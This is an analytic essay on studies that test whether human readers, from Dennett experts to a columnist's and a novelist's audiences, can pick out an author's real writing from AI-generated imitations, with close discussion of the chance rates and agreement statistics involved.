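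So the fans were noticing something the verses had in common that did not depend on who wrote them. My best guess is subject matter, since a rater could match one verse about money with another, but the study has no direct test of this.

 

Literature specialists also judge genre by key words. *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (Gero, Kedzie and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that keeps a sentence's nouns, verbs and adjectives and changes its pronouns, prepositions and punctuation to suit another genre. Three doctoral candidates in English literature first sorted 90 real sentences into gothic novels, philosophy and science fiction, and got 80%, 88% and 80% right. On the converted sentences, they named the intended genre only 17% to 24% of the time, below the 33% expected from guessing. They explained that they had relied on key words, so they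 took any mention of space to mean science fiction. Gero and colleagues call this the "vampires in space" problem, because a gothic sentence rewritten as science fiction still has a vampire in it.

This result is much easier to interpret than the rap study's because the readers also judged real sentences. They scored 80% or higher on those, which shows that they could do the task. Their failure on the converted sentences must therefore come from the sentences themselves or from how the readers understood genre.

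People working from memory have done far better than the rap fans on real texts. Volunteers in Tikhonov and Yamshchikov's survey, who had to name the Russian poet or songwriter behind a verse, had chance-corrected scores of 0.45 to 0.53, against 0.11 for the fans, who had a sample in front of them. The volunteers had an easier task, since four very different Russian writers are easier to tell apart than a dozen rappers. Still, the comparison suggests that providing a sample does not guarantee that the task will be easy.

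### A three-question entrance test

Some researchers now screen their raters. In *HyperStyler*, Shin, Jeon and colleagues (2026) built a program that rewrites a short text in the style of a particular Reddit user, based on a handful of that user's comments. They recruited crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk as judges and gave them a three-question test. For each question, workers read five texts by each of two authors, then said which author had written another text. Only workers who answered all three questions correctly could judge the program.

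The test measures the skill that raters will need, and because every text in it is real, every question has a right answer. But with only three questions, it's too short. Someone who guesses passes one time in eight (0.5³), while a worker who can answer 80% of such questions passes only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). If half the applicants guess and the other half are right 70% of the time, guessers will make up 27% of those who pass. Requiring 15 right answers out of 20 would admit about 2% of guessers and 80% of the workers who are right 80% of the time, but the test would take much longer.

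In the main task, raters read eight texts by the target author, then chose between a text by a different Reddit user and the program's rewrite of it. Three raters judged each pair and the majority decided. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10, which means two raters agreed roughly 55% of the time. Shin and colleagues give no figure for unscreened workers, so we can't tell whether the screening test helped.

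HyperStyler's rewritten texts won 61% of these choices, and the other systems' won between 44% and 59%. With 100 pairs of authors, random choices would usually produce a score between 40% and 60%, so only HyperStyler's score is distinguishable from chance, and barely. Raters still preferred its output significantly more often than that of GPT-5.4 (47%), an OpenAI model working from instructions and samples.

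Votes with low agreement can still be useful. If every pair had a right answer and the raters made their mistakes independently, 55% agreement would mean that each rater was right about 66% of the time and the majority of three about 73%. Averaged over enough pairs, such votes can rank two systems reliably, but they are weak evidence about any single text.

### One set of judgements, two agreement scores

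Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, tested their program SEAMS, which rewrites students' forum posts so that they still read like student writing but are harder to trace to their authors. On each of 180 items, college and graduate students saw an original post and two rewritten versions, one by SEAMS and one by a rival method, and chose the version that sounded more like the original writer or called the two equally similar. Twenty-four students completed the study, and SEAMS won 71%, 67% and 67% of judgements against its three rivals. Agreement between the students on these judgements was 0.103 by Krippendorff's alpha but 0.303 by Gwet's AC1.

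Both coefficients have the same form as kappa but differ in how they calculate expected agreement. With two options, one of which raters choose a share q of the time, the formulas are roughly:

alpha: expected agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

AC1: expected agreement = 2q(1 − q)

When q is one half, alpha and AC1 both have an expected agreement of 0.5. As one option becomes more popular, alpha's expected agreement rises towards 1 and AC1's falls towards 0, so the same observed agreement produces a lower alpha and a higher AC1.

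Excluding the "equally similar" answers, SEAMS won about 68% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is then 0.565 for alpha and 0.435 for AC1. If pairs of raters agreed 61% of the time, alpha would be 0.10 and AC1 would be 0.31, almost exactly the published figures.

Li and colleagues prefer AC1 because alpha understates agreement when nearly every item favours the same method. Their argument has some merit. The two versions appeared in random order, so a student clicking at random would choose SEAMS half the time, and a 68% preference is a sign that people were reading. But two students clicking at random would also agree half the time, which is higher than the chance agreement used in AC1. Using 50% as the expected agreement gives (0.61 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.22. By this simplified calculation, alpha understates agreement and AC1 overstates it, but agreement is modest whichever statistic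 a researcher reports.

An earlier experiment by the same researchers gives some idea of what the sample contributed. Students compared a real post with a generated post on a different subject, without any reference text, and said which one they or their peers would be more likely to write. SEAMS and two rival methods did equally well, each winning between 55% and 60% of comparisons with real posts. In the second experiment, raters had an original post to compare against, and SEAMS beat both rivals. That experiment also kept the content the same across versions, so raters could no longer be influenced by differences in subject, and the sample may not fully explain the change in results.

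It's less clear that the students were judging likeness to the writer. SEAMS's versions shared more words with the original posts than the rivals' did, with an overlap score of 65 against 55 to 61. A rater could have favoured SEAMS after recognising phrases from the original post. The rating would then measure likeness to that one post, and a faithful imitation of the student might not repeat any of that post's phrases.

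### Raters who won't choose

How discerning raters seem can depend on whether they are allowed to avoid a choice. Jangra, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o answer the same writing request twice, once with a sample of an author's writing and once without. Three annotators read a text by the author and said which answer better reflected its style. They could also say that both did, that neither did, or that they couldn't tell the difference. "Both" was the most common response, and the three annotators picked one of the two answers on only 91, 35 and 43 of the 396 items.

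The annotators agreed with one another on style 64% of the time. Jangra and colleagues call this moderate to high and compare it with a chance rate of 20% for five options. That rate assumes that annotators use all five options equally often, which they clearly did not. If every undecided response had been "both", annotators answering at random in these proportions would have agreed about 74% of the time. The undecided responses were spread over three options, so the actual chance rate is lower, but most of the agreement may still be between annotators who both gave undecided responses.

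"Both" may often have been the right answer. The same model wrote both texts in response to the same request, and the researchers noticed that the version written with a sample often missed the author's slang, ellipses and odd capitalisation. A control with real texts would have helped here too, but the researchers ran one only on automatic judges, which had to decide which of two real texts of the same kind was by the author of a reference text. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, was right 81% of the time, and a simple count of shared word sequences was right 70% of the time. On the two GPT-4o texts, GPT-4.1 picked the one written with a sample only 68% of the time. Without the same control for the human annotators, their indecision could mean either that the imitations were weak or that the annotators were poor at recognising an author's style.

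### What a handful of samples leaves out

A sample can show an author's frequent habits, such as long sentences, missing capitals or a favourite kind of rhyme. Raters matched GZA's verses from a single example, and GPT-4.1 usually identified the right author from one reference text. Orekhov objects to samples because he thinks a style is found in an author's whole body of work, but this is too strong if taken literally.

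Rare habits are harder to show. If an author does something in one text out of 20, eight randomly chosen samples will miss it 66% of the time. It's harder still to show what an author never does. A rater who has read eight texts without a semicolon can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that the author uses one in up to 31% of texts. After 300 texts without one, the limit is 1%. A rater who has read that many, unlike one who has read eight, has grounds to reject an imitation for containing something the author would never write.

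How much raters can learn from a few samples also depends on the writer. Shin and colleagues used a style-recognition program to measure how much each writer's sentences differ from that writer's average. The difference was about 0.4 for Reddit users and 0.23 for journalists, so eight sentences probably represent a journalist better than a Reddit user. The texts in the study were only one to three sentences long, which, as Shin and colleagues acknowledge, is too short to show how an author develops an argument or paces a story.

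Researchers could provide more samples. The rap fans took about two minutes to read five verses and choose. At that pace, a rater would need just under two hours to read all 287 of GZA's verses in the collection, and more than ten to read Lil' Wayne's 1,564. By then the rater would know the source. None of these researchers varied the number of samples. An experiment could test raters after different amounts of reading and compare them with long-standing fans, to find out how much reading they need to match the fans.

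## Experts on Daniel Dennett picking out his real answers

Judges who have read an author's work for years are extremely hard to find for most authors, but they were fairly easy to find for Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher who wrote about consciousness, free will and machine minds. His colleagues knew his work well, and he helped to nominate them for an experiment. In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on Dennett's writings and asked 25 of these experts to pick out his real answers from the model's. They were right about half the time. Visitors to a philosophy blog did almost as well, which casts some doubt on the idea that knowing an author makes someone a better judge.

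### Forty machine answers

Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) first trained smaller pilot models on about half of Dennett's publications, nearly two million words, as they describe in *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*. They removed headers, footnotes and bibliographies by hand, because stray ones in the output would look mechanical, and cut the text into pieces of at most about 750 words. For the final version they used the largest GPT-3 model and a fuller collection of 15 books and 269 articles.

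This model gave inconsistent answers when Strasser and colleagues asked it four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness (roughly, inner experience). Two replies leaned towards yes and two towards no. None gave the answer that Strasser and colleagues thought true to Dennett, which is that machines could in principle be conscious but that the term "phenomenal consciousness" is objectionable. An expert should be well placed to catch mistakes like these.

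For the quiz, Dennett wrote paragraph-long answers to ten questions, on topics such as God, free will and animal pain. Eric Schwitzgebel's blog post *Results* (2022) explains how the team produced four machine answers for each question. They asked the model the same question in an interview format and cut each reply off at the first full stop where it was about as long as Dennett's answer. They kept the first four replies that were long enough and did not contain the words "Interviewer" or "Dennett". These rules excluded about a third of the replies, and the team did not select among the rest for quality.

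Experts and blog readers guessed which of the five answers was Dennett's, then rated how much each answer sounded like him. The third group, college graduates who take part in online studies for pay, saw five of the ten questions.

| Group | People | Average right | Share right | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennett experts | 25 | 5.08 of 10 | 51% | 0.39 |
| Blog readers | 302 | 4.81 of 10 | 48% | 0.35 |
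| Ordinary participants | 98 | 1.20 of 5 | 24% | 0.05 |

The researchers had predicted that experts would get at least 80% right, a chance-corrected score of 0.75. Strasser and colleagues made the same prediction about professional philosophers in general, so they seem to have thought that philosophical training would be enough to reach that score.

Converting the experts' 51% to a two-way choice helps compare them with judges who chose between two texts. The conversion assumes that a judge's chance of picking an answer is proportional to how much it sounds like Dennett. To pick Dennett's answer over four machine answers 51% of the time, a judge must find it about four times as Dennett-like as a typical machine answer, since 4.1 / (4.1 + 4) is 0.51. With only one machine answer to reject, the same judge would be right about 80% of the time. The conversion is rough because the machine answers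 varied a lot in quality.

Schwitzgebel later noticed that he had cut three of the forty machine answers to the wrong length. This doesn't matter, because based on the published counts, the experts' accuracy without the three affected questions would be between 47% and 55%.

### What 25 experts can rule out

Experts identified 0.27 more of Dennett's real answers than blog readers did, on average (95% interval −0.59 to 1.13, p = 0.54). If the two groups were equally good at the task, a gap at least this large would occur more than half the time.

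The experts scored far below 80%, and their advantage over blog readers is unlikely to be more than about one answer in ten. But even one more correct answer in ten would be a useful advantage, and the study can't rule that out. The width of the interval implies that a comparison of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 1.2 answers. To detect a gap of half an answer as reliably, the researchers would have needed about 250 experts, and there may not be that many experts on Dennett.

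Some people were better than others at picking out Dennett's answers, but belonging to the expert group doesn't explain much of the difference. Most experts scored between 3 and 8, one scored 9 and none scored 10. The interval implies that individual scores had a standard deviation of about 2.1 answers, whereas luck would give at most 1.6 if everyone were equally good.

### Pages read

The group labels are a poor guide to who had read a lot of Dennett. Schwitzgebel and colleagues asked people how many pages of his work they had read, and 68% of the experts and 18% of the blog readers reported more than 1,000. There were far more blog readers than experts, so those percentages come to about 54 blog readers and 17 experts. The other eight nominated experts reported 1,000 pages or less, perhaps three of his books.

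Because the groups overlap, comparing them understates any effect of reading. The share of heavy readers differs by 50 percentage points between the groups, so if only heavy reading mattered, the gap between the groups would be half the gap between heavy and lighter readers. The observed gap of 0.27 would then mean that heavy readers score about half an answer better, and the top of the interval, 1.13, would mean more than two answers. The result that experts did no better than blog readers is therefore compatible with reading making a considerable difference.

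*Results* reports that 64% of the blog readers had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. The other 36% had read little or nothing. If the well-read group performed like the experts, the light readers must have averaged about 4.3 out of 10 for the blog readers' overall average to be 4.81. Ordinary participants would have scored only 2.4 on ten questions at their rate, so something other than reading Dennett would account for most of the blog readers' advantage. This estimate is rough, though. If the experts' true average were 5.9, near the top of its margin of error, the light readers' average would drop to about 2.9. Comparing scores by pages read within the blog group would test the effect of reading Dennett better than any comparison between the groups.

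Asking people how many pages of an author they have read has some advantages over nomination or a five-point scale of familiarity. Two people who answer "over 1,000" mean roughly the same thing, and everyone can answer about the same author. Orekhov's students rated only the poet they had picked, which made his comparison nearly useless. Counting pages still relies on memory, and it treats all pages alike. Someone who read three of Dennett's books in 1995 and someone who read his last three would give the same answer but expect different opinions from him.

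Counting pages read also measures familiarity with the wrong kind of writing for this quiz. Dennett's answers were single paragraphs written for an interviewer, and a commenter on *Results* pointed out that people who know him from books and papers may never have seen him be so quippy. This may be less of a problem for readers of other writers, but Hanania, in *Can AI Replace Me Already?*, also found little relationship between regular readership and accuracy.

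### Asking for Dennett and asking for a human

The large gap between blog readers (0.35) and ordinary participants (0.05) may not be due to familiarity, because the two groups did different tasks. Blog readers and experts looked for Dennett's answer. The researchers assumed that most ordinary participants wouldn't know him, so they didn't name him. Instead, they told these participants that a well-known philosopher had written one of the answers and a computer program the other four, and asked them to find the answer by "the actual human philosopher".

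Without Dennett's name, participants who had read him lost a clue they could have used, though it would have been little help to anyone who had never heard of him. The instruction also pushed everyone towards a different question, whether an answer sounded like a human or a machine. People are bad at judging this, and Clark and colleagues' workers also scored at chance on GPT-3 texts.

The groups also differed in other ways that could have affected their scores. Among the blog readers, 57% had a graduate degree in philosophy. Regular visitors also had some familiarity with GPT-3's writing, because Schwitzgebel had published posts written by it on the same blog the previous November. The blog readers had chosen to take a difficult quiz about a philosopher, and one of them spent over an hour on it. The ordinary participants were promised an extra dollar for getting three out of five right,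 which someone guessing would manage about 6% of the time.

The 98 people in this group probably did slightly better than guessing. Their average of 1.20 amounts to about 118 right answers, against 98 expected by chance, and guessing would produce at least that many less than 2% of the time. A fair comparison would give Dennett's name to half of this group and give half of the blog readers instructions without it. If the name made a difference only to people who had read him, that would be evidence that familiarity with the source affects performance.

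### First names, jokes and "I think"

Some clues to which answers were Dennett's had little to do with his philosophy. He referred to other philosophers he knew as "Dave" and "Jerry", and the model did not. A commenter on *Results* who scored 5 noticed this near the end and explained that the model had learned from books, where Dennett would use surnames. A reader could work this out without having read 1,000 pages of Dennett, either by knowing something about how the model was made or by sensing that a person talks about friends differently from a textbook.

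Another commenter scored 8 and thought this was perhaps partly because they had ruled out every answer containing the phrase "I think". *Results* prints all the answers to two of the ten questions, so the rule can be tested on those. On both, it eliminates three of the four machine answers and keeps Dennett's. Someone who applied the rule and then guessed between the two remaining answers would be right half the time on each question, whereas only 20% of the experts were right on the first, which is about robots with beliefs. The rule may do worse on the other eight questions, and people who post their scores in public are likely to be those who scored well. Still, the machine answers tend to contain the phrase, and a reader can notice this during the quiz.

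A simple fact about the source, such as a publication date, could also help. In one machine answer about free will, Dennett's book *Freedom Evolves* is due to appear next year. It came out in 2003, so Dennett can't have written that in 2022. A commenter who had never heard of Dennett before mentioned this date, so even this clue didn't require having read him.

Some readers identified Dennett by his jokes, while others thought a glitch had tacked them on. He ended his answer about robots by recommending the old-fashioned method, "have a baby", and told anyone ready to give up the freedom to consider reasons that "We'd have to institutionalize you." One commenter, who had read little Dennett but knew GPT-3's tendency to drift onto a neighbouring topic, took the second joke for a "GPT swerve" and rejected the real answer with some confidence. Familiarity with the generator can therefore mislead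 raters as well as help them, at least when the human writer does something the machine is known for.

Readers with no clear idea of Dennett relied on what they expected from philosophers in general. One blog reader, commenting on a later post, recalled that on some questions none of the five answers sounded right, because none addressed the question directly. The five included Dennett's real answer. Reading some of his interviews would have helped that reader more than further training in philosophy, because the training had created the expectation of a direct answer.

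### Rejecting Dennett because he disagreed with himself

The robot question was whether we could build a robot that has beliefs, and whether chess machines, whose beliefs may be convenient fictions, differ in an important way from human beings. Dennett replied that today's smart machines don't have beliefs, because they are not autonomous agents and can't act on beliefs. Five of the 25 experts chose this answer, exactly the number expected by chance. Eleven chose a machine-generated answer that said some robots already have beliefs and cited the work of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Eight chose one that treated a chess computer's internal representations as a kind of fiction.

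Schwitzgebel's *DigiDan's "Mistake"* (2025) argues that the experts went wrong because they knew Dennett's work so well. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dennett was famous for the view that something has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational believer is an effective way to predict what it will do. He said that chess programs meet this standard, since the best way to predict one is to assume that it thinks its queen is in danger and wants to protect her. He became much more sceptical about AI only late in life, and those writings are a small part of his work. A reader who knew all of it would therefore expect the earlier view, which a model trained on all of it would also tend to produce.

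That explanation is plausible, but nobody asked the experts for their reasons, and there are other explanations. P.D. Magnus, commenting on *Results*, objected that Dennett's reply doesn't answer the questions, which were about what we could build and what it would take. The jokes may also have put experts off, as they did some blog readers. If Schwitzgebel is right, people who have read a lot of early Dennett should do worse on this question than philosophers who have read none. The other explanations don't predict this. The 302 blog readers probably include enough of both groups to check.

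It is also unclear whether the experts were wrong about Dennett's views. He told Schwitzgebel afterwards that he wished he had added a sentence, because he still held that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort. In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, he judged most of the machine answers "pretty good" and said he would sign a few without further ado. An expert who picks one of those has correctly identified something Dennett believes, but the quiz marks it as an error because the answer key records only what he wrote on one occasion. Schwitzgebel compares a replica to an average of a person's output over time. An expert's idea of an author is probably similar, so neither will reflect the author's changes of mind.

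The robot question explains only part of the experts' poor showing. If all 25 had got it right, their average would have risen from 5.08 to 5.88, still well short of 8. A change of mind doesn't explain the result on free will, where 11 experts picked one machine answer and fewer picked Dennett's. That machine answer opens by calling the question huge and complex, then says that there are different types of freedom. The second remark is common among compatibilists, who think that free will can exist even if physical causes determine everything. Dennett was a leading compatibilist, so the answer fits his position, but it is bland. In their pilot runs, Strasser and colleagues had noticed that some settings made the model produce more of these evasive openings, such as saying that there is no easy answer to the question. Someone with their experience of the model might have been suspicious of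 an answer that experts on Dennett found attractive.

Schwitzgebel thinks in retrospect that the model captured the content of Dennett's philosophy better than his style, and that it lacked his wit. If so, experts who judged by content were relying on what the model did best. They may have known Dennett's style well but given it too little weight.

### Bad answers that only experts noticed

Experts did slightly better in their ratings than in their guesses. On a scale from 1 ("not at all like what Dennett might say") to 5 ("exactly like"), they gave Dennett's real answers an average of 3.5 and the machine's 2.3. Even the real answers were rated, on average, only between "somewhat" and "a lot" like him, which makes sense if the experts were comparing each one with a typical Dennett answer.

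The experts gave two of the machine answers an average score of 1.20 each, which means at least 20 of the 25 experts gave each answer the lowest possible mark. Ordinary participants gave one of these answers an average of 2.18 and the other 3.59. Apparently anyone could tell to some extent that the first was bad, but ordinary participants rated the second about as highly as experts rated Dennett's real answers.

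Source familiarity ought to matter most for an answer like the second, which reads well and is wrong only because Dennett wouldn't say it. Ordinary participants didn't know who the philosopher was, so their 3.59 is a judgement about philosophers in general and isn't really a mistake. But a researcher who relied on such raters would have passed an answer that nearly every expert considered worthless as an imitation. These are only two answers out of forty, and picking the ones that experts hated most will exaggerate the disagreement. Still, the forced choice hides this kind of knowledge completely, because an expert who rejects a hopeless answer with certainty gets no credit for it if they then choose wrongly between the two that remain.

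### Whether experts were recognising copied sentences

If the model had memorised Dennett's books, experts who chose its answers would have been choosing Dennett's own words. Schwitzgebel heard this objection from audiences and addressed it in *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (2022). A plagiarism checker found 5% overall similarity between the machine answers and its comparison texts, and no matches with the training material. A direct search for shared strings of words found five strings of at least seven words and sixteen of six words. The longest, at eleven words, is mostly the title of one of Dennett's books. The others are phrases like "there is no such thing as a".

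One of the seven-word strings, "figure out what it ought to do", comes from a machine answer to the robot question. No expert chose that answer, so a few of Dennett's words in a row evidently weren't enough to make a passage sound like him.

A reader of the post asked how much Dennett's own answers repeated his earlier work. Without that figure, it's hard to say how much repetition is normal. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) provides this kind of baseline for other authors and newer models. It measures overlap on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that two passages use exactly the same words, and finds that an author's genuine texts overlap with the closest match in their other writing by 0.33 on average. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations scored at least 0.90, even under instructions not to copy. Such instructions did reduce copying by other models, from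 13 copied sentences to 1 for GPT 5.2 Pro and from 38 to 2 for Grok 4.1.

Heavy copying from Dennett's work would be a serious problem for a repeat of the Dennett quiz. It would affect experts most, because a newcomer can't recognise a sentence from *Consciousness Explained*. An expert who recognised one might pick it because Dennett wrote it, or reject it because he would hardly quote himself word for word to an interviewer, so the score would depend on how the expert thought the test worked.

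### Philosophers and newer models

The experts' 51% result applies to GPT-3 working from one philosopher's collected works and giving a single reply at a time. Schwitzgebel insisted that this was not a Turing test, in which a judge questions a hidden partner and decides whether it is human. He had no doubt that experts would have identified the model in a longer conversation. Knowing Dennett's work could help there, because an expert could ask about an obscure argument and follow up on the answer, rather than only react to a fixed paragraph on the topic of a preset question.

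Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma has since built a replica of him, called e-Schwitz. Sharma describes a trade-off between fidelity and novelty, in which a perfectly faithful replica could only quote its author and a very inventive one would no longer sound like anyone in particular. Judges who know the corpus well can check fidelity, but they may have no passage to recall when a replica answers a question its author never discussed.

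In later studies comparing a living philosopher with a stronger model, raters judged the quality of the replies rather than picking out the philosopher's. Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher at New York University, writes an advice column called The Ethicist for the *New York Times*. In the pilot for *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people with experience of ethical decisions judged whether his replies to twenty dilemmas or GPT-4's were more useful. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of his replies as a sample so that differences in style would not influence the choice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues found that Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than the column's. According to Scientific American, there were 900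 raters. A rater can prefer GPT-4o's advice and still know which reply is Appiah's, so these ratings can't be compared with the experts' 51%.

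## Regular readers of a columnist and a novelist

Few writers have a circle of academic experts like Dennett's, but any writer with a newsletter or blog can test their own readers. In May 2026, the American political commentator Hanania wrote two short op-eds, had two chatbots write their own versions of each, and asked people on X and Substack to pick out his. Regular readers did about as well as everyone else, while confident readers did much better than doubtful ones.

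### Two op-eds in three versions

The first op-ed was about Graham Platner, a populist candidate in Maine's Democratic Senate primary. The second asked whether *Abundance*, a book co-written by Ezra Klein, would lead Democratic states to fix their housing policies, or whether the economist Mancur Olson was right that such policies are hard to undo once people have a stake in them. The chatbots were ChatGPT and Claude Opus 4.7, a predecessor of Opus 5.5. Hanania's prompts told the models to write in his style, set a length and listed the arguments to make, but allowed them to add others he could plausibly make. The prompts contained no samples of his writing, so the models had to rely on what they had learned about him in training. He used the first version from each model unedited.

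| Op-ed | Responses | Picked the real text | Picked Claude's | Picked ChatGPT's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platner | 613 | 67% | 18% | 16% |
| *Abundance* | 592 | 47% | 38% | 16% |

The chance rate with three options is 33%, so the chance-corrected scores are about 0.5 and 0.2. Their average is close to the 0.35 that blog readers scored when trying to pick out Dennett's answers.

The second score slightly overstates readers' ability, because few people mistook ChatGPT's version for the real one, and anyone who had ruled it out was choosing between two texts. Among those who chose either the real *Abundance* op-ed or Claude's, 55% chose the real one, compared with 79% for the Platner op-ed. The 55% is a small majority for an audience judging its own columnist, but it is probably not luck, since about 500 people guessing at random would produce a split that uneven only about 2% of the time.

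Hanania concludes from the *Abundance* result that Claude can write his essays well enough to fool all but the most sophisticated readers. The Platner result doesn't fit this, since two thirds of a mostly self-selected crowd got it right. The 20-point gap between the two op-eds could have several causes. The *Abundance* text was shorter, at 400 to 500 words against about 700. The Platner text also contained a sentence that Hanania thought gave it away, saying that Platner's insensitive remarks about women who make sexual assault allegations don't generally bother him. He considered cutting it but left it in to test the models under real conditions. Two texts are too few to show which result is closer to how his readers would do on a typical column.

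### Why regular readers had little advantage

Hanania found little sign of a relationship between accuracy and being a regular reader on the Platner op-ed. He says familiarity with his work did not predict accuracy on the *Abundance* op-ed. This agrees with the comparison between Dennett experts and blog readers, and comes from a much larger sample.

The sample is less helpful than its size suggests because he recruited it from his own audience, and most respondents had presumably read him. If one in ten had barely read him, a comparison of those 61 people with the other 552 would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 18 points on the Platner op-ed, and would often miss a smaller one. The survey is better at comparing occasional readers with devoted ones. Having read three hundred columns rather than thirty may well make little difference for a text of 500 words, but that would leave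 open whether the first thirty help. Respondents also rated their own familiarity, and they may have understood "regular" and "occasional" differently.

The prompts probably reduced the value of familiarity too. Regular readers know the columnist's opinions, but all three versions expressed those opinions because he had told the models what to argue. Readers could therefore judge only by the style and by whatever the models had added. His best-known articles are 5,000 to 10,000 words long, so even the style of a brief op-ed may have been slightly unfamiliar, much as Dennett's quips were to people who knew his books.

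Readers could also succeed without knowing his writing. One commenter on the results had identified both real texts from syntax alone, using signs of machine writing such as groups of three and constant hedging. A survey respondent reasoned that a chatbot's safety filters would have blocked the remark about assault allegations. Both relied on their familiarity with the generator. If many people did the same, daily chatbot users who didn't know his writing might have scored close to 67% on the Platner op-ed, and a regular reader who rarely uses chatbots might have done worse.

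Two columnists could test whether knowing the source helps by having each of their audiences judge imitations of both writers. If it does, each audience should do relatively better on its own columnist.

### Recognising Bukele

After each choice, Hanania asked people for their reasons. On the *Abundance* op-ed, people who were right tended to mention unions, which he dislikes and often cites as a cause of bad policy. People who were wrong tended to mention Nayib Bukele, the president of El Salvador, whom Claude's version used as an example. The prompt had said only that authoritarianism isn't necessarily the answer if abundance fails, and Hanania thinks Claude added Bukele because it had read his articles.

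So a reader who remembered those articles would find a familiar subject in the machine-generated text. Recognizing the subject couldn't help the reader tell the two texts apart, because the model had learned the same fact about the author. Of the 32 people who mentioned Bukele or El Salvador, only 10 (31%) picked the real text, compared with 47% of all respondents.

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. People who chose Claude's version had more reason to mention Bukele because he appears in it, so those who mentioned him would be mostly wrong even if his name had influenced nobody. He also came up in only 22 of roughly 314 wrong answers, although not everyone gave a reason. Showing that familiarity misled people would require asking them beforehand whether they knew that Hanania writes about El Salvador, then checking whether those who did were more likely to choose Claude's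 version.

One respondent's answer shows how it could happen. The respondent picked Claude's version because of its contempt for admirers of authoritarian governments. The passage called their argument "cope" and mocked people who couldn't name three Salvadoran cabinet ministers. The respondent found this typical of Hanania's style and consistent with his views on conservatives. That describes his writing reasonably well, but Hanania can't name a single Salvadoran minister and doesn't think it matters, since one can judge the crackdown on crime from the data. To reject the passage, a reader would have to know which insults he considers fair, and that is harder to learn from his columns than which countries he writes about.

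Readers who knew Hanania's writing well did not always get credit for it. Claude's version of the Platner op-ed used the word "unhinged", which Hanania says he would never use. One respondent ruled out Claude's version for that reason but then chose ChatGPT's, so the answer was counted as wrong.

Other mistakes had more to do with what readers assumed about chatbots than with how well they knew Hanania's writing. Claude compared Bernie Sanders to a substitute maths teacher having a stroke, and one reader thought the joke too funny and politically incorrect for a machine, a mistake that reader would have made about any columnist.

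### Confidence as a guide to who is right

Before participants read the texts, Hanania asked how confident they were that they could tell his work from a machine's. On the Platner op-ed, 81% of the most confident participants were right, compared with 48% of those with no confidence, or about 0.7 and 0.2 after correcting for chance. Confidence reported after answering predicted accuracy even better. Confidence also predicted accuracy on the *Abundance* op-ed.

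This is surprising, given how misplaced the non-experts' confidence was in Russell and colleagues' study. Hanania's question may have worked better because it covered several kinds of knowledge. A person might feel confident from having read him for years or from using Claude every day, and a question about readership covers only the reading. Since readership made little difference, much of the well-founded confidence presumably came from other kinds of knowledge.

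Some of the 33-point gap may have come from people using detection software. The program Pangram classified all six texts correctly, and Hanania removed the few people who admitted to using it. Anyone who used it and didn't admit it would have been both confident and right. A small number of such people couldn't have produced the whole gap, but they would have widened it, especially for confidence reported after answering.

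The same level of confidence also corresponded to different accuracy at different ages. Among people aged 45 and over who rated their confidence at 4 or 5 before reading, 40% were right about the Platner op-ed. Among people under 30 who rated theirs at 1 or 2, 63% were right. Keeping only the confident judges would improve the panel's accuracy on average, but it would exclude less confident young readers and keep older ones who did worse.

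Hanania says people aged 55 and over did worse than chance on this op-ed. His percentages imply that 10 of the 41 were right. A group that size would do that badly by guessing about one time in seven, so it is safer to conclude that they did no better than chance. Their score is still far below the 67% for the whole sample. On the *Abundance* op-ed, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for confidence. He attributes this to the sample size, but nearly as many people answered that question as the other.

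Age could also have hidden an effect of familiarity. If older respondents were more likely to be regular readers and less likely to know how chatbots write, the two differences would partly cancel out. He took age into account when comparing men with women, but he doesn't report doing so for regular and occasional readers.

### Fantasy readers on a novelist's blog

The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence had put a similar question to his blog's readers the previous year. In *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, Lawrence (2025) describes eight very short stories, four by ChatGPT and one each by Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts, Miles Cameron and himself. Visitors voted on whether a human or a machine had written each one. About 3,000 people voted on the first story and 1,129 on the eighth. As a group, the voters were right about three stories, wrong about three and too evenly split to call on the other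 two.

Lawrence compares this to tossing a coin, which is accurate for the crowd's overall score. But thousands of people who were guessing would have split almost evenly on every story. Instead, a sizeable majority thought Wurts's story was by a machine, and another correctly thought Lawrence's was by a human. His readers were responding to something, but it had little to do with who wrote the story.

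Their success with Lawrence's story is consistent with his blog's readers recognising their favourite author, but it's weak evidence that they did, because he didn't ask what anyone had read or tell anyone to look for a particular author. One commenter who was sure about his story said its concept was cleverer than they expected of AI, a judgement that requires no knowledge of Lawrence. All four writers usually produce long novels, often in series, so their fans were again judging an unfamiliar form. The writers' own skill didn't clearly help them either, as the only one who had reported back got four out of five guesses wrong.

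### A model trained on Vauhini Vara

The novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara persuaded Tuhin Chakrabarty, one of the researchers behind the study of MFA readers, to let her compete with a model fine-tuned on her own writing. Her readers had a harder task than Hanania's. Fine-tuned models show fewer of the habits that helped readers spot his chatbots, so Vara's readers would have had to rely more on knowing her.

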